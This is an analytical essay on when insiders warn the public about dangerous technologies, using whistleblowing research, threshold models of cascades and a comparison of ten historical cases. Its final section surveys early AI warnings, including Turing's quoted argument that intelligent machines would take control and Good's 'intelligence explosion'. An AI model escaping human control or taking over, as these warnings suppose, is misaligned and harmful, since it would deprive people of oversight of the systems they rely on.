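The best data on this come from research on fraud, harassment and other misconduct at work. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples covering 18,781 people. Features of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more closely related to what people said they would do in an imagined case than to what people did about wrongdoing they had seen. Studies that rely on imagined cases may therefore make whistleblowers seem more predictable than they are.

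In the real cases, employees with longer service were more likely to have reported what they saw, but "reporting" in this research usually means telling a manager. Vadera, Aguilera and Caza (2009) reviewed the field in *Making Sense of Whistle-Blowing's Antecedents* and found that long-serving employees tend to report internally and newer ones externally. Newcomers may not know whom to tell inside the organisation, and they have had less time to grow loyal to it. The evidence is thin, because one of the main studies on external reports used 63 court cases about wrongful firing, and several other studies found no relationship. If the pattern is real, an organisation full of long-serving staff would produce more internal warnings and fewer public alarms.

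People in higher positions also seem somewhat more likely to report wrongdoing, though several studies found no difference. Vadera and colleagues describe more consistent evidence that people report more often when they see it as part of their job. Supervisors often have an explicit duty to report, so the effect of rank may partly reflect that duty. There is also some evidence that strong commitment to an organisation discourages reporting. In a survey of 613 management accountants, those moderately committed to their organisation were more likely to say they would report wrongdoing than those less or more committed.

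Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, surveyed 1,416 employees of private companies in China, Germany and Russia. Almost one in five had suspected serious fraud or corruption at their current company, and he asked them whether they had reported it. He asked the others to imagine such a case and say whether they would report it. His main comparison covers 215 real decisions and 906 imagined ones on a scale from 1 to 5, where a real "no" counts as 1 and a real "yes" as 5. A difference of 0.04 on this scale therefore equals one percentage point in the chance of reporting.

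In the real cases, each extra point of fear of retaliation on a five-point scale lowered reporting by 0.32, or 8 percentage points. In the imagined cases it lowered reporting by 0.08, and Oelrich concludes that people underestimate how much fear will affect them. This conclusion is shaky because people who had faced a real case could only be at one end of the reporting scale or the other, while people imagining a case could also choose answers in between, such as "rather likely". The same influence would therefore produce a bigger number in the real cases. When Oelrich kept only the firmest imagined answers and used a method designed for yes-or-no outcomes, the two effects were −0.40 and −0.35, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

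Neither rank nor length of service had a significant effect on reporting. In the real cases, each step up the hierarchy was associated with about 3 percentage points more reporting (95% confidence interval roughly −2 to +8). With only 215 real cases, Oelrich could easily have missed an effect per step that adds up to a large difference between the bottom and top of a company. But he also found that senior employees were hardly less afraid. Fear of retaliation had a correlation of −0.02 with rank and −0.08 with length of service. If seniority protected people as much as the theory assumes, senior employees should have felt safer.

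Their fear is reasonable. *What Happens After Whistleblowing* (Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues, 2025), a review of existing research, found that whistleblowing is often associated with significant harm to the person who spoke.

A person's relationship to the wrongdoer may matter more. *Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing* (Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis, 2022) combined 22 experiments with 4,316 participants. Each randomly varied how close the participant was to an imagined wrongdoer. Personal closeness, such as friendship, lowered willingness to report by 0.46 standard deviations, while closeness in rank raised it by 0.34. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random participant who was personally close to the wrongdoer would be more willing to report than one who was not about 37% of the time, compared with 50% if closeness made no difference.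 For closeness in rank, the figure is about 60%.

Both effects could discourage warnings about a dangerous technology. A junior scientist would have to contradict much more senior people, and a senior one might have to contradict longtime friends. But these experiments measured what people said they would do, and they concerned misconduct. A scientist who thinks a colleague's experiment is too risky is not accusing anyone of misconduct, which may make it easier to speak to the colleague and harder to justify going to the press.

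Surveys like Oelrich's can't test the prediction about people who leave. He asked about the respondent's current company, so he missed cases in which someone had reported a fraud and then resigned or been fired. Even if leavers speak freely, the public may have to wait for them. Suppose that one employee in ten leaves each year, for reasons unrelated to the danger, and that everyone who knows about it speaks on the day they leave. If only one person knows, the average wait is ten years. If 20 people know, the wait for the first departure is

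1 / (20 × 0.1) = 0.5 years

Relying on people who have left the organisation to speak therefore causes little delay when many people have the knowledge, but a very long delay when only a few do. The first person to speak would then be a field insider, even if nobody still at the organisation had said anything.

### Professors with tenure

Universities should be a good place to test the effect of job security, because tenure gives some scientists much more of it than others. *Is tenure justified* (2007) surveyed 1,004 randomly selected faculty members at top-ranked institutions about how their colleagues would respond to dilemmas involving teaching, research and wrongdoing. Respondents thought full professors were more likely to expose wrongdoing than anyone of lower rank, including associate professors with tenure. Promotion to full professor was a better predictor than tenure. Perhaps people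 stay careful as long as they need their colleagues' approval, and tenured associate professors still need it for promotion.

In the survey, respondents at every level thought their colleagues were more likely to use their academic freedom than they were themselves, which can't be true of everyone. This mistake could keep people silent, because a scientist who expects a braver colleague to speak has a reason to wait.

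Career stage also seems to have little to do with whether scientists want to speak in public. Beets, Calice and colleagues (2025), in *University scientists’ willingness to participate in public engagement*, surveyed 528 science faculty at a large American university. The correlation between years since a scientist's highest degree and willingness to write for the press, talk to journalists or advise officials was close to zero (−0.04). Earlier-career scientists were a little more willing to address the public directly, for example on social media (−0.19). Yet earlier research that Beets and colleagues cite found that later-career scientists did more of the writing, interviews and advising. They may do more because they are invited more often, not because they are more willing. Most of this activity is explaining research, which is much safer than telling the public that a colleague's research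 is dangerous.

Climate advocacy is closer to a warning. Fabian Dablander and colleagues surveyed more than 9,000 researchers from all disciplines and career stages in 115 countries. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Scientists and climate change extreme concern and high level of engagement* (2024), 29% had engaged in climate advocacy, 23% had joined legal protests and 10% had taken part in civil disobedience. Many more said they were willing, and *How scientists can contribute to the social movements essential to protecting climate* gives the figures as 58%, 47% and 45%. These percentages are probably too high for scientists in general, because the researchers emailed more than 250,000 academics and fewer than 4% replied, and people who were already active had more reason to reply.

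The University of Amsterdam does not break the figures down by seniority, but its summary separates what makes researchers unwilling to act from what stops willing ones. Unwillingness came from fear of repercussions, fear of losing credibility and doubts about whether advocacy works. Willing researchers faced practical barriers, such as a lack of time, skills or contacts. Social Science Space's *Survey suggests university researchers feel powerless to take climate change action* (2024) describes a similar divide by career stage in Britain. Early-career researchers in particular lacked institutional support, such as job security, while mid-career researchers were more likely to complain of a high workload, so those who gain a permanent job may then be held back by their workload instead.

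Knowledge of the danger did seem to matter. *Actions speak louder than words* notes that climate researchers in Dablander's survey reported, on average, twice as many civic actions as other researchers. This fits the idea that insiders speak up more, although people who already care about the climate may also be more likely to study it. The bigger limitation is that scientists had been warning about climate change for decades before the survey. A professor who joins a climate march adds to an alarm that many others have raised, so the survey can't show who would have spoken up first.

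### The cost of a false alarm

Tenure protects a professor's salary but not their reputation among colleagues. If people stay silent mainly because they fear looking foolish, job security won't help much, which might be one reason its effects are so hard to find.

Some arithmetic shows why this fear is worst for unlikely disasters. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *C* the credit that a warner gets for being right, and *B* the blame for being wrong. Warning improves a person's reputation on average only if

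p × C > (1 − p) × B

or, rearranged, if C / B is greater than (1 − p) / p. For a danger with a 99% chance of being real, almost any credit is enough. At 5%, the credit has to be 19 times as large as the blame, and at 1% it has to be 99 times as large. People who stay silent may also face blame if the disaster happens, but only if others find out what they knew. Paying people to expose fraud increases *C*, but this can't do much for someone who warns of a 1% risk, because 99 times out of 100 there will be no disaster to point to.

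Society's interests are different. Suppose a virus has a 5% chance of killing two million people, and a $10 billion vaccine would prevent every death. The vaccine would save 100,000 lives on average, at $100,000 each, which is cheap by the standards of rich countries. Yet 19 times out of 20 the money will look wasted, and people will remember who asked for it.

*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies, with 5,342 participants, on whether the fear of being wrong deters people from raising an alarm. In the first, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts who saw a 5% chance of an extremely dangerous virus within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine. The researchers told half that their names would be public and the other half that they would stay anonymous. On a scale from 1 to 7, average willingness to warn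 was 4.56 in the public group and 5.25 in the anonymous group. Average concern about blame was 4.12 in the public group and 2.90 in the anonymous group.

Another study compared unlikely and likely risks with about the same expected harm. The 539 American participants imagined a storm that was either 1% likely to kill 100 million people or 99% likely to kill one million. In the scenario, they planned to warn the public under their own names but could give up a quarter of a month's income to stay anonymous. They were more willing to pay when the storm was unlikely (3.67, compared with 3.24), and they also expected more blame. A group of 381 Chinese participants was more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity in both cases. In a further study, 498 elected local officials in the United States considered using a newspaper article to warn of a loss of revenue, and they too preferred anonymity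 more when the loss was large but unlikely.

Caviola and colleagues also surveyed 500 AI researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Participants imagined warning society and the government over the next five years about one of two dangers of advanced AI. One was severe but unlikely, the other was likely but only moderately severe, and Caviola and colleagues described them as equally important to prepare for. Participants worried more about being criticized for warning of the severe, unlikely danger (an average of 3.56, compared with 2.96 for the other).

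People were also more willing to warn of a danger that anyone could check, such as an asteroid visible in the sky, than of one that depended on an expert's judgement. Insiders in a new field usually have only arguments to offer, so they are most afraid of being wrong when they are the only people who could give a warning. Novelty can therefore delay an alarm through *s* as well as by keeping outsiders ignorant.

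People who expect blame for a false alarm are probably right. Caviola and colleagues found that participants considered a warning less justified if the disaster didn't happen, even though the warner could not have known that it wouldn't. Judges and lawyers made the same mistake, which psychologists call outcome bias. Climate scientists seem to have had an easier time. According to *Advocacy defending science or destroying it*, surveys found that advocacy doesn't inherently hurt their credibility. But climate scientists were right about the warming, so their experience can't reassure someone considering a warning about a 1% risk.

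Because these experiments used imagined scenarios, they give a poor estimate of how many real experts would speak. Even the participants who had to use their own names were on average more willing than not to warn, scoring 4.56, which is above the middle of the scale. Yet only 0.5% of callers to the British whistleblowing charity had gone to the media on their first attempt. Unlike the participants, the callers had jobs to lose and could tell a manager first. The difference between the experimental groups is more trustworthy, because the researchers assigned people to them at random.

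The scenarios also left out some drawbacks of anonymity. The researchers assured participants in the virus study that decision-makers would take the warning seriously whether or not it carried a name. In reality, decision-makers might ignore an anonymous warning about a hypothetical virus. The participants also knew the exact probability, while real experts argue about it. The AI researchers knew their subject, but they rated how much they worried about criticism, not whether they would stay silent. Some of them may also be in such demand that they can put up with a good deal of criticism.

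### Who goes first

In another of the studies, people were much more willing to warn of an unlikely disaster if others had already done so. The first-warner problem is that the first person to speak has nobody to share the blame with if the warning turns out to be wrong. This may also affect real behaviour. According to *Actions speak louder than words*, not knowing anyone who is already involved is a key barrier to scientists' joining climate protests. But it could also be that scientists who want to protest choose friends who do.

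The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much can depend on who is willing to go first. He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. His main example was a riot, but the idea also applies to warnings. Suppose 100 people know about a danger. One has a threshold of 0 and will speak regardless of what the others do. Another will speak once one person has spoken, another once two have, and so on up to someone who needs all 99 others to go first. The first person's warning prompts the second to speak, those two warnings prompt the third, and this continues until all 100 have spoken.

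Now change a single person, so that the one who needed one other speaker needs two. The thresholds are then

0, 2, 2, 3, 4, …, 99

The first person speaks and nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two others to speak. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. A survey would find almost identical opinions in the two groups, yet all 100 people in one group warn the public and only one person in the other does.

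This breaks the assumption that alarms are independent. In the original example, insiders and outsiders each had an alarm rate of 0.5 a year, and one in ten insiders who noticed the danger would speak. Suppose now that only a tenth of the willing insiders would go first, and the rest would speak only after somebody else had. Until the first alarm, the insiders' rate is

100 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05 a year

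The insiders' chance of warning first falls from 50% to 9%, and the expected wait for an alarm from either group rises from one year to 1.8 years. If the insiders were the only people who could warn, the wait would rise from two years to 20. Once anyone had spoken, all the insiders who had already noticed the danger and were waiting for someone else to speak first would speak at once.

Afterwards, it might look as though the insiders had been eager to warn people all along. A historian who counted their many statements could easily overestimate how likely they had been to speak first, and the public might even credit them with raising an alarm that a journalist had raised. The dates of statements therefore matter more than their number when comparing past cases. An insider who spoke a week after a newspaper article may have had a threshold of 1, meaning they would speak only after one other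 person had.

Differences of opinion can help start a cascade. Caviola and colleagues ran a simulation in which experts disagreed about how likely a disaster was. The experts who considered it most likely had the least reason to fear being wrong, so they spoke first and made speaking easier for the others. A field where everyone privately puts the danger at 5% could stay silent longer than one where most people put it at 2% and a few at 60%. The first people to speak will therefore often hold unusually strong views, and their colleagues may dismiss them for it.

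Seniority may matter more for whether others follow than for a person's own willingness to speak. Granovetter's simple example counts everyone equally, but a Nobel laureate's warning may reassure more people than a student's. In the earlier group, only the person with threshold 0 spoke. If that person were so eminent that the others counted the warning as two, the two people with threshold 2 would also speak, and everyone else would follow. If that person were a student whom nobody counted, the others would stay silent. A senior person may set off a cascade without being any braver than average.

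People must also know that others have spoken up. In a secret project or a company, several employees may each have given an internal warning without knowing about the others. Someone who would speak up if three others did may never learn that three already have. Managers can therefore prevent a cascade by keeping these warnings separate, without threatening anybody.

A cascade can spread a false alarm as easily as a true one. In the group where everyone speaks, 99 of the 100 people speak partly because others have, so the 100 warnings are not independent judgements. The number of speakers is not a reliable measure of the evidence unless we also know how many of them had examined the danger for themselves.

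### Joint letters and anonymous warnings

A joint letter solves the first-warner problem by letting several people go first together. In the group where only one person spoke, suppose this person drafts a letter and promises to publish it only with three signatures. The two people with threshold 2 can sign, because each will have two companions. Once the three have published, the person with threshold 3 can speak, then the person with threshold 4, and so on until all 100 have spoken, even though nobody's threshold has changed.

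The organiser of a letter needs to keep the signatures private until there are enough of them, since early signers would otherwise face the exposure they hoped to avoid. The public hears nothing while the signatures are being gathered. The organiser may also have to weaken the warning to suit more cautious signers, as Szilard did with his petition. A letter can bring a warning forward if nobody would have spoken alone, but it will delay the warning if someone who was about to speak waits for the letter.

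Anonymity directly addresses the fear of blame. Caviola and colleagues propose a system through which experts could publish their estimates and arguments anonymously. Readers would see each person's expertise, and perhaps the type of organisation they work for, so that the warnings were credible. If the system also checked that the warnings came from different people, it could show experts how many of their colleagues agreed with them. That might be enough to persuade those with higher thresholds for speaking out to do so under their own names.

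But blame also discourages careless warnings, so an anonymous system would probably attract more false alarms. The researchers suggest another approach that still names the experts. An institution could regularly ask its experts to list every risk they see, including unlikely ones, with an estimate of each. Answering would be part of their job rather than something they volunteer to do, which fits the finding that people report more when they see it as part of their role. But the warnings would stay internal unless the institution published the answers.

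Warners can also protect themselves a little by saying how likely the disaster is. After a false alarm, participants in one of the experiments trusted the warner more and blamed them less if the original warning had included the probability. Someone who says there is a 5% chance of disaster hasn't been proved wrong when nothing happens, though a headline may leave out the number.

Anonymity helps least when very few people know about the danger. If only five employees saw a test result, their managers can narrow the source of a leak to those five.

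## How well each explanation fits the past cases

This section applies every explanation to every past case, including those it doesn't obviously fit. This is a harder test than matching each explanation only with cases that suit it, as when novelty seems to explain the recombinant DNA case and secrecy seems to explain the Volkswagen case. The comparison excludes AI so that the AI case can later be used to test any pattern found in the older ones.

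### Ten cases side by side

In the table, a technology is new if hardly anyone outside the group working on it could yet judge its dangers. Work is secret if an employer or government restricted what insiders could reveal. "Insiders" means the group whose speech or silence is in question in each case, such as Rowland and Molina for ozone, Exxon's scientists for climate, and Volkswagen's engineers for the emissions software.

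| Case | Technology | Secrecy | Insiders' employer | First insider to warn | That warning was | First public alarm | Danger real? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain reaction | New | Open | University | Mid-career, no permanent post | Internal | A newspaper, after physicists published | Yes |
| Atmospheric ignition | New | Secret | Government | Senior | Internal | Unclear, after the war | No |
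| 1945 petition | New | Secret | Government | Senior | Internal | Unclear, after Hiroshima | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA | New | Open | University | Junior | Internal | Insiders | No |
| Ozone | Old | Open | University | Senior | Public | Insiders | Yes |
| Exxon | Old | Secret | Company | Senior | Internal | Scientists elsewhere | Yes |
| Challenger | Old | Secret | Company | Senior | Internal | Nobody until the accident | Yes |
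| Brookhaven collider | New | Open | University | None warned | None | An outsider | No |
| Volkswagen | Old | Secret | Company | Not known | Internal | Engineers at a university | Yes |
| Mirror bacteria | New | Open | University | Not known | Public | Insiders | Not yet known |

Insiders were the first to warn the public in the recombinant DNA, ozone and mirror bacteria cases. It is hard to say who first warned the public about the two wartime dangers, because anyone could discuss the subject once the government revealed the bomb. Both count here as cases where insiders were not first, because the insiders said nothing publicly while the work was secret.

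All three false alarms concern new technologies, and all four old technologies turned out to be dangerous. This pattern is probably an accident of which cases were selected, because saccharin, one of the four alarms that Hansen and Tickner accepted as false, had been on the market for decades.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary if the outcome never happens without it, and sufficient if the outcome always happens with it. Rubinson and Ragin (2025), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis for Qualitative Field Research*, give the example of HIV infection. It is necessary for AIDS because nobody develops AIDS without it, but it is no longer sufficient because treatment now prevents AIDS in many infected people.

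Often no single condition is necessary or sufficient for an outcome. Ragin, in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis and Fuzzy Sets*, imagines an industry in which workers strike when new technology arrives while wages stagnate, and also when managers cut overtime while outsourcing work. Each pair of grievances is enough to cause a strike, but a researcher who examined the four grievances separately would find exceptions to all of them.

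Ragin developed qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) to find such combinations in a modest number of cases. The researcher lists every possible combination of conditions in a truth table and sorts the cases into its rows. If two rows have the same outcome and differ in only one condition, that condition made no difference there, and the researcher drops it. To test necessity, the researcher takes only the cases with the outcome and calculates the share that had the condition. To test sufficiency, the researcher takes only the cases with the condition and calculates the share that had the outcome. Rubinson and Ragin call these shares consistency, and for cases such as organisations they recommend at least 0.9 for necessity and 0.8 for sufficiency.

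Here the outcome is that insiders warned the public first:

| Condition | Necessity: insider-first cases with the condition | Sufficiency: cases with the condition where insiders were first |
|---|---|---|
| New technology | 2 of 3 | 2 of 6 |
| No secrecy | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| University employer | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Senior first warner | 1 of 2 known | 1 of 5 |

Novelty is neither necessary nor sufficient for insiders to raise the alarm first. They were first in two of the six cases with new technologies and one of the four with old ones, which are similar rates. A university employer and the absence of secrecy each look necessary but not sufficient. Seniority is also neither necessary nor sufficient, but the table provides only a weak test of it because almost every insider whose rank we know was senior.

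The "3 of 3" result for secrecy is weaker than it looks. If the three insider-first cases were chosen at random from the ten, all three would be among the five open cases in 10 of the 120 possible combinations, or one in 12. With four conditions tested, such a coincidence is not surprising.

### Pairs that separate the explanations

Novelty and secrecy often occur together, so the useful cases are those with one and not the other. The ten cases cover all four combinations:

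| | Open | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| New | 2 of 4: recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria, but not the chain reaction or the collider | 0 of 2: ignition, petition |
| Old | 1 of 1: ozone | 0 of 3: Exxon, Challenger, Volkswagen |

Secrecy fits these cases better than the age of the technology does. The biologists working on recombinant DNA and the physicists behind the 1945 petition were both worried about new technologies they were building, but only the biologists could publish, and only they told the public. Age made no such difference among cases that were equally secret. Recombinant DNA was a newer technology than the one behind ozone depletion, but both were open, and insiders spoke first about both. Atmospheric ignition involved a newer technology than Challenger, but both were secret, and insiders spoke first about neither.

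The four cases that were both new and open had different outcomes. In QCA this is a contradiction, and Rubinson and Ragin treat it as a reason to go back to the cases, since a researcher may have misclassified one or left out a condition that matters. Both seem to have happened here. Szilard chose to keep the chain reaction secret, so his case arguably belongs with the secret ones. The omitted condition seems to be whether insiders believed there was a danger, which the Brookhaven physicists did not. With those two changes, insiders were first whenever the work was open and some of them believed in the danger, and never otherwise.

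That rule fits all ten cases, but this is less impressive than it seems because the rule comes from adjusting the conditions after seeing the outcomes. With enough adjustments, some rule will fit any ten cases. Half of the rule is also close to a truism, since people rarely warn about dangers they don't believe in.

A worse problem is that no pair of cases separates secrecy from the type of employer. The five cases of open work are the same five that involve university scientists. The cases include no university scientists doing secret work and no company scientists doing open work.

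### Noticing, speaking and being heard

Secrecy changed who heard insiders' warnings but did not stop insiders from giving them. In all five secret cases, someone warned a colleague, a manager or an official. The warnings went first to Compton, Stimson's office, Exxon's managers, NASA and Volkswagen's managers rather than to the public. The records may partly explain this pattern, because if nobody mentioned a secret danger even to a colleague, there would be no memo of it.

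Novelty does better at predicting who notices. In five of the six cases with new technologies, insiders saw the danger before outsiders did. The exception is the collider, where there was no danger. But insiders also noticed first at Thiokol and Volkswagen, where the technology was old and the evidence was hidden. Either new technology or hidden evidence seems to be enough for insiders to notice first, but neither ensures that they speak publicly.

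The employer could affect all three steps. Rowland, for example, was free to choose his question, publish the answer and hold a press conference. Career stage mostly affects how the listener reacts. Pollack was a young researcher, yet his telephone call led to the end of Mertz's experiment, while some of the world's most eminent physicists could not get a petition to the President. Rank probably mattered less than the fact that Pollack was dealing with a colleague and the physicists with an army.

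Here too, who raised the alarm first is a separate question from how long the alarm took. The longest waits between an insider's noticing and the first public alarm were about eight years for Volkswagen, which was secret, and more than five for the chain reaction, which was officially open. The wait over the arms race lasted only months, because the government announced the bomb. In the secret cases where the public had to wait, the wait was ended not by an insider but by an outside event, such as Hiroshima, the loss of Challenger, or a test on an American road.

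### Reversing the doubtful codings

In *Enhancing Sensitivity Diagnostics for Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, Thiem, Spöhel and Duşa quote the sociologist John Goldthorpe's warning that putting even one case on the wrong side of a yes-or-no division could change the whole result. Researchers who use the method therefore often recode cases whose coding is disputable and rerun the analysis. The coding of several of the ten cases is open to dispute.

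Exxon published some of its climate projections, so its research may count as open. And many of the wartime physicists were professors on loan to the government, so they may count as university scientists. Each change supplies one of the missing kinds of case:

| Coding | Insiders first when work was open | Insiders first at universities | Better predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the main table | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | Neither |
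| Exxon's research was open | 3 of 6 | 3 of 5 | University employer |
| The wartime physicists were university scientists | 3 of 5 | 3 of 7 | No secrecy |
| Both changes | 3 of 6 | 3 of 7 | Both conditions together (3 of 5) |

A critic of companies and a critic of secrecy could each get the answer they wanted from the same ten cases by changing one judgement. The last row, which includes both changes, is perhaps the most plausible because both are reasonable. It suggests that insiders speak first only when they work in the open and for a university, but only the Exxon case supports the claim that openness is not enough.

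The classification of ozone matters even more. If the insiders are the chemists who worked for CFC manufacturers, then insiders were not first, leaving only recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria as insider-first cases. Both are new, so novelty would be present in 2 of 2 insider-first cases instead of 2 of 3, and would count as "necessary". The main table does not classify ozone this way because nothing suggests that the manufacturers' chemists knew of the harm. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* also uses CFC damage before 1974 as an example of ignorance, meaning that people did not even know what kind of harm to look for. Still, the main evidence against the novelty explanation depends on how we classify two chemists.

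Thiem and his co-authors also describe a test that flips each case's outcome, one at a time. Flipping any of the five open cases preserves the table's tidiest finding, that the absence of secrecy is necessary for insiders to be first. Flipping any of the five secret cases breaks it, because one of the four insider-first cases would then be secret. The petition is the most likely of these to change. Its outcome would flip if its signers and their colleagues were the first to warn the public about an arms race after Hiroshima and that warning were counted.

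Even with perfect coding, ten hand-picked cases can't establish how often insiders speak. Rubinson and Ragin stress that QCA describes the cases studied and can't support inferences about a wider population. These ten were chosen because they are well documented, which favours disasters, court cases and famous scientists. They also aren't independent. Szilard appears in two of them, two come from the same wartime project, and the biologists worried about mirror bacteria deliberately imitated their predecessors by meeting at Asilomar. A few cases can refute a claim that something always or never happens, but they can't show that secrecy cuts the chance of a public alarm by a particular amount, such as half.

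### The European Environment Agency's case histories

*Late lessons from early warnings* (European Environment Agency, 2001) offers a partial check against a larger collection of cases. Experts on 14 hazards had to establish when each early warning was given and what people did with it. The earliest account of the danger of asbestos came from Lucy Deane, one of the first women to inspect factories in Britain. According to the agency, in 1898 she listed asbestos work among four dusty occupations with "easily demonstrated danger" to workers' health. As a regulator, she was an outsider. One of the volume's twelve lessons is that governments should use lay and local knowledge alongside specialist knowledge.

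The second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), adds cases relevant to the missing combinations. In the late 1960s the Johns-Manville Corporation began lining water pipes with a plastic whose production used the solvent PCE. Scientists had already published a good deal about the solvent's hazards, yet it leached into New England's drinking water undetected until 1976. This looks like a company case without secrecy, and no employee appears to have warned the public. But the company seems to have missed the signals, so employees may have stayed silent because they hadn't noticed the hazard.

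Leaded petrol does not fit the novelty explanation well. In 1925, when it was new to the American market, many experts warned that it would harm people's health. Lead had been known as a poison since ancient times, so people who had never worked on engines could judge the danger. For decades afterwards, industry and the researchers it paid supplied most of the information, and independent scientists did not challenge them effectively until the 1960s and 1970s.

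At Minamata, in Japan, the chemical company Chisso knew it was discharging methylmercury into the bay and hindered research into the disease that followed. Cranor's chapter *Protecting early warners and late victims* mentions that a Chisso company doctor was harassed. It also includes a list, by the agency's David Gee, of ten named scientists who were harassed over early warnings. The doctor seems to be the only one who worked for the company responsible. Cranor thinks private employees run a particular risk of dismissal or demotion, which might be why so few appear on the list.

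The histories suggest that being first to warn often achieves little. The European Environment Agency found that decision-makers effectively ignored even "loud and late" warnings, including those about asbestos and acid rain, because of short-term economic and political interests. This agrees with the main table on companies, though the agency chose mostly warnings that nobody acted on.

### Clarke and Eddy's credible warners

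In their book *Warnings*, Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism adviser, and R. P. Eddy ask instead which warners deserve belief. They call an expert whose correct warning goes unheeded a Cassandra, after the prophetess of Greek myth. In MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, Clarke describes a credible warner as a recognised expert in the field who works from data and invites other experts to prove the warning wrong. According to NDU Press (2017), the book's full guide to judging warnings has 24 factors, including whether officials have the expertise to follow the evidence and whether the event has ever happened before.

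Clarke's three tests would have screened out Wagner's letter about black holes at Brookhaven. They would also have screened out Pollack, who had little standing and no data, and the danger he feared turned out to be minimal. But Rowland and Boisjoly were both right, and someone applying the tests strictly might have dismissed them, because Rowland was new to atmospheric chemistry and Boisjoly, though an expert, could not quantify his concern when NASA asked. Secrecy also makes the third test hard to pass, since a warner can't invite criticism from people who are not allowed to see the evidence.

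Clarke's examples at MIT included flooding in New Orleans, the Fukushima nuclear accident and al Qaeda, all dangers that proved real. Clarke and Eddy would need to apply the tests to a similar number of false alarms to learn whether they distinguish good warnings from bad ones. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) credits them with above-average skill at choosing which warnings to investigate but doubts that they explained how they chose.

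Their account does fit the first-warner problem. Clarke says that decision-makers who hear a warning tend to ask which other experts agree, and the first person to speak may not be able to name any.

### The dispute over messages to space

AI Impacts found that scientists prefer to keep debates about extinction among themselves, which fits the main table well. In seven of the nine cases in which an insider gave any warning, the first warning was internal. Two of those seven, atmospheric ignition and recombinant DNA, are also on AI Impacts' list, so they can't independently confirm its finding. Without them, the count is five of seven.

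Its most useful case is missing from the table. Around 2005, scientists who search for extraterrestrial life began to dispute whether to send messages as well. Supporters argued that an advanced civilisation could probably detect Earth's ordinary radio signals anyway. A 2006 article in *Nature* called the risks small but worth taking seriously. David Brin and others asked for a conference, and Brin says most of their colleagues ignored them.

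A committee of the International Academy of Astronautics is the closest thing the field has to a regulator. In 2007 it drafted a principle that an international body representing humanity should decide whether to send messages, but nobody adopted it. In 2010 Stephen Hawking, who was not part of this community, made headlines by saying that sending messages was a bad idea. The committee updated its principles that year but still didn't address sending messages. In 2015, 28 scientists and business leaders, including Elon Musk, called for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent more, and the argument remains unsettled.

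The rule that fitted all ten cases predicts that these insiders would go straight to the public, because the work was unclassified, no company stood to lose a product, and some of them believed in the danger. But Brin preferred to keep the matter among colleagues to protect the field's reputation. The dispute and Szilard's private campaign suggest that insiders often choose to keep a danger to themselves, and that official secrecy merely requires them to do what they would often have done anyway. The dispute also weakens the argument from the wartime cases, because some of those physicists might have stayed quiet even if the army had let them talk.

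### Predictions for the AI record

The explanations make different predictions about AI, and some of them could fail.

- If novelty gives insiders a head start in noticing, they should lead when a capability is new and lose that lead as outside expertise grows. Early warnings from people in neighbouring fields, or from people with no technical background, would count against this.
- If secrecy decides who hears a warning, employees should raise concerns internally before they raise them in public, and they should say less publicly about unreleased models than about published research. An outside event should end the public's wait more often than an employee does.
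- If the employer matters apart from secrecy, company researchers should be slower to warn than university researchers even about work that companies have published. This is the combination that the ten cases lack, so AI could settle more here than they can.
- If job security matters, the people who go first should be harder to hurt than colleagues who knew the same things and kept quiet. People who sign later, once others have spoken, should differ less from those colleagues. A list of signatures cannot test this without some record of who declined to sign.
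- If discretion matters even where no rule requires it, researchers should have debated the danger among themselves for years before many of them took it to the public, including in the years when they were free to publish.

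## Who warned about AI, and when

People who warn about AI may claim that machines might escape human control, that particular companies are acting unsafely, or that particular systems are dangerous. Anyone can imagine machines escaping control, but accusing a company takes some knowledge of how it works, and judging a system usually takes access to it. Different people therefore made each claim first, at widely separated dates.

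### Machines that escape human control

If outsiders count, public warnings about AI are older than the computer. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country whose people had destroyed their machines for fear that the machines would evolve and supplant them. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, mentioned the book when he discussed the subject in 1951. AI Impacts quotes his argument that intelligent machines would not die and could "converse with each other to sharpen their wits", so people should at some stage expect them to take control.

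The best-known warnings of the next decade or so also came from mathematicians close to the new technology. Norbert Wiener of MIT had founded cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. He warned in *Science* in 1960 that a machine might act too fast for people to step in, so they had better be sure its purpose was the one they really wanted. I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, in which a machine better than people at every intellectual task designs still better machines and leaves human intelligence far behind. He thought such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

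Turing and Good were insiders, as far as there was a field, and Wiener was nearly one. But nobody could build the machines they described, and their warnings led to little public debate.

From about 2000, the people who warned most insistently about AI worked outside machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is self-taught, co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He at first wanted to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI, but came to believe it would be deadly unless somebody worked out how to control it. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the case at length in *Superintelligence* (2014).

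Specialists joined them slowly. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, published an article on the danger in the spring of 2014 with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Wilczek had brought up strangelets in the Brookhaven dispute. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks made modern AI possible, became well known for warning about AI only in 2023. That March, Bengio and Russell signed an open letter calling for a moratorium on developing the most advanced systems. Hinton left Google soon afterwards to discuss the risks more openly, according to Fortune (2023).

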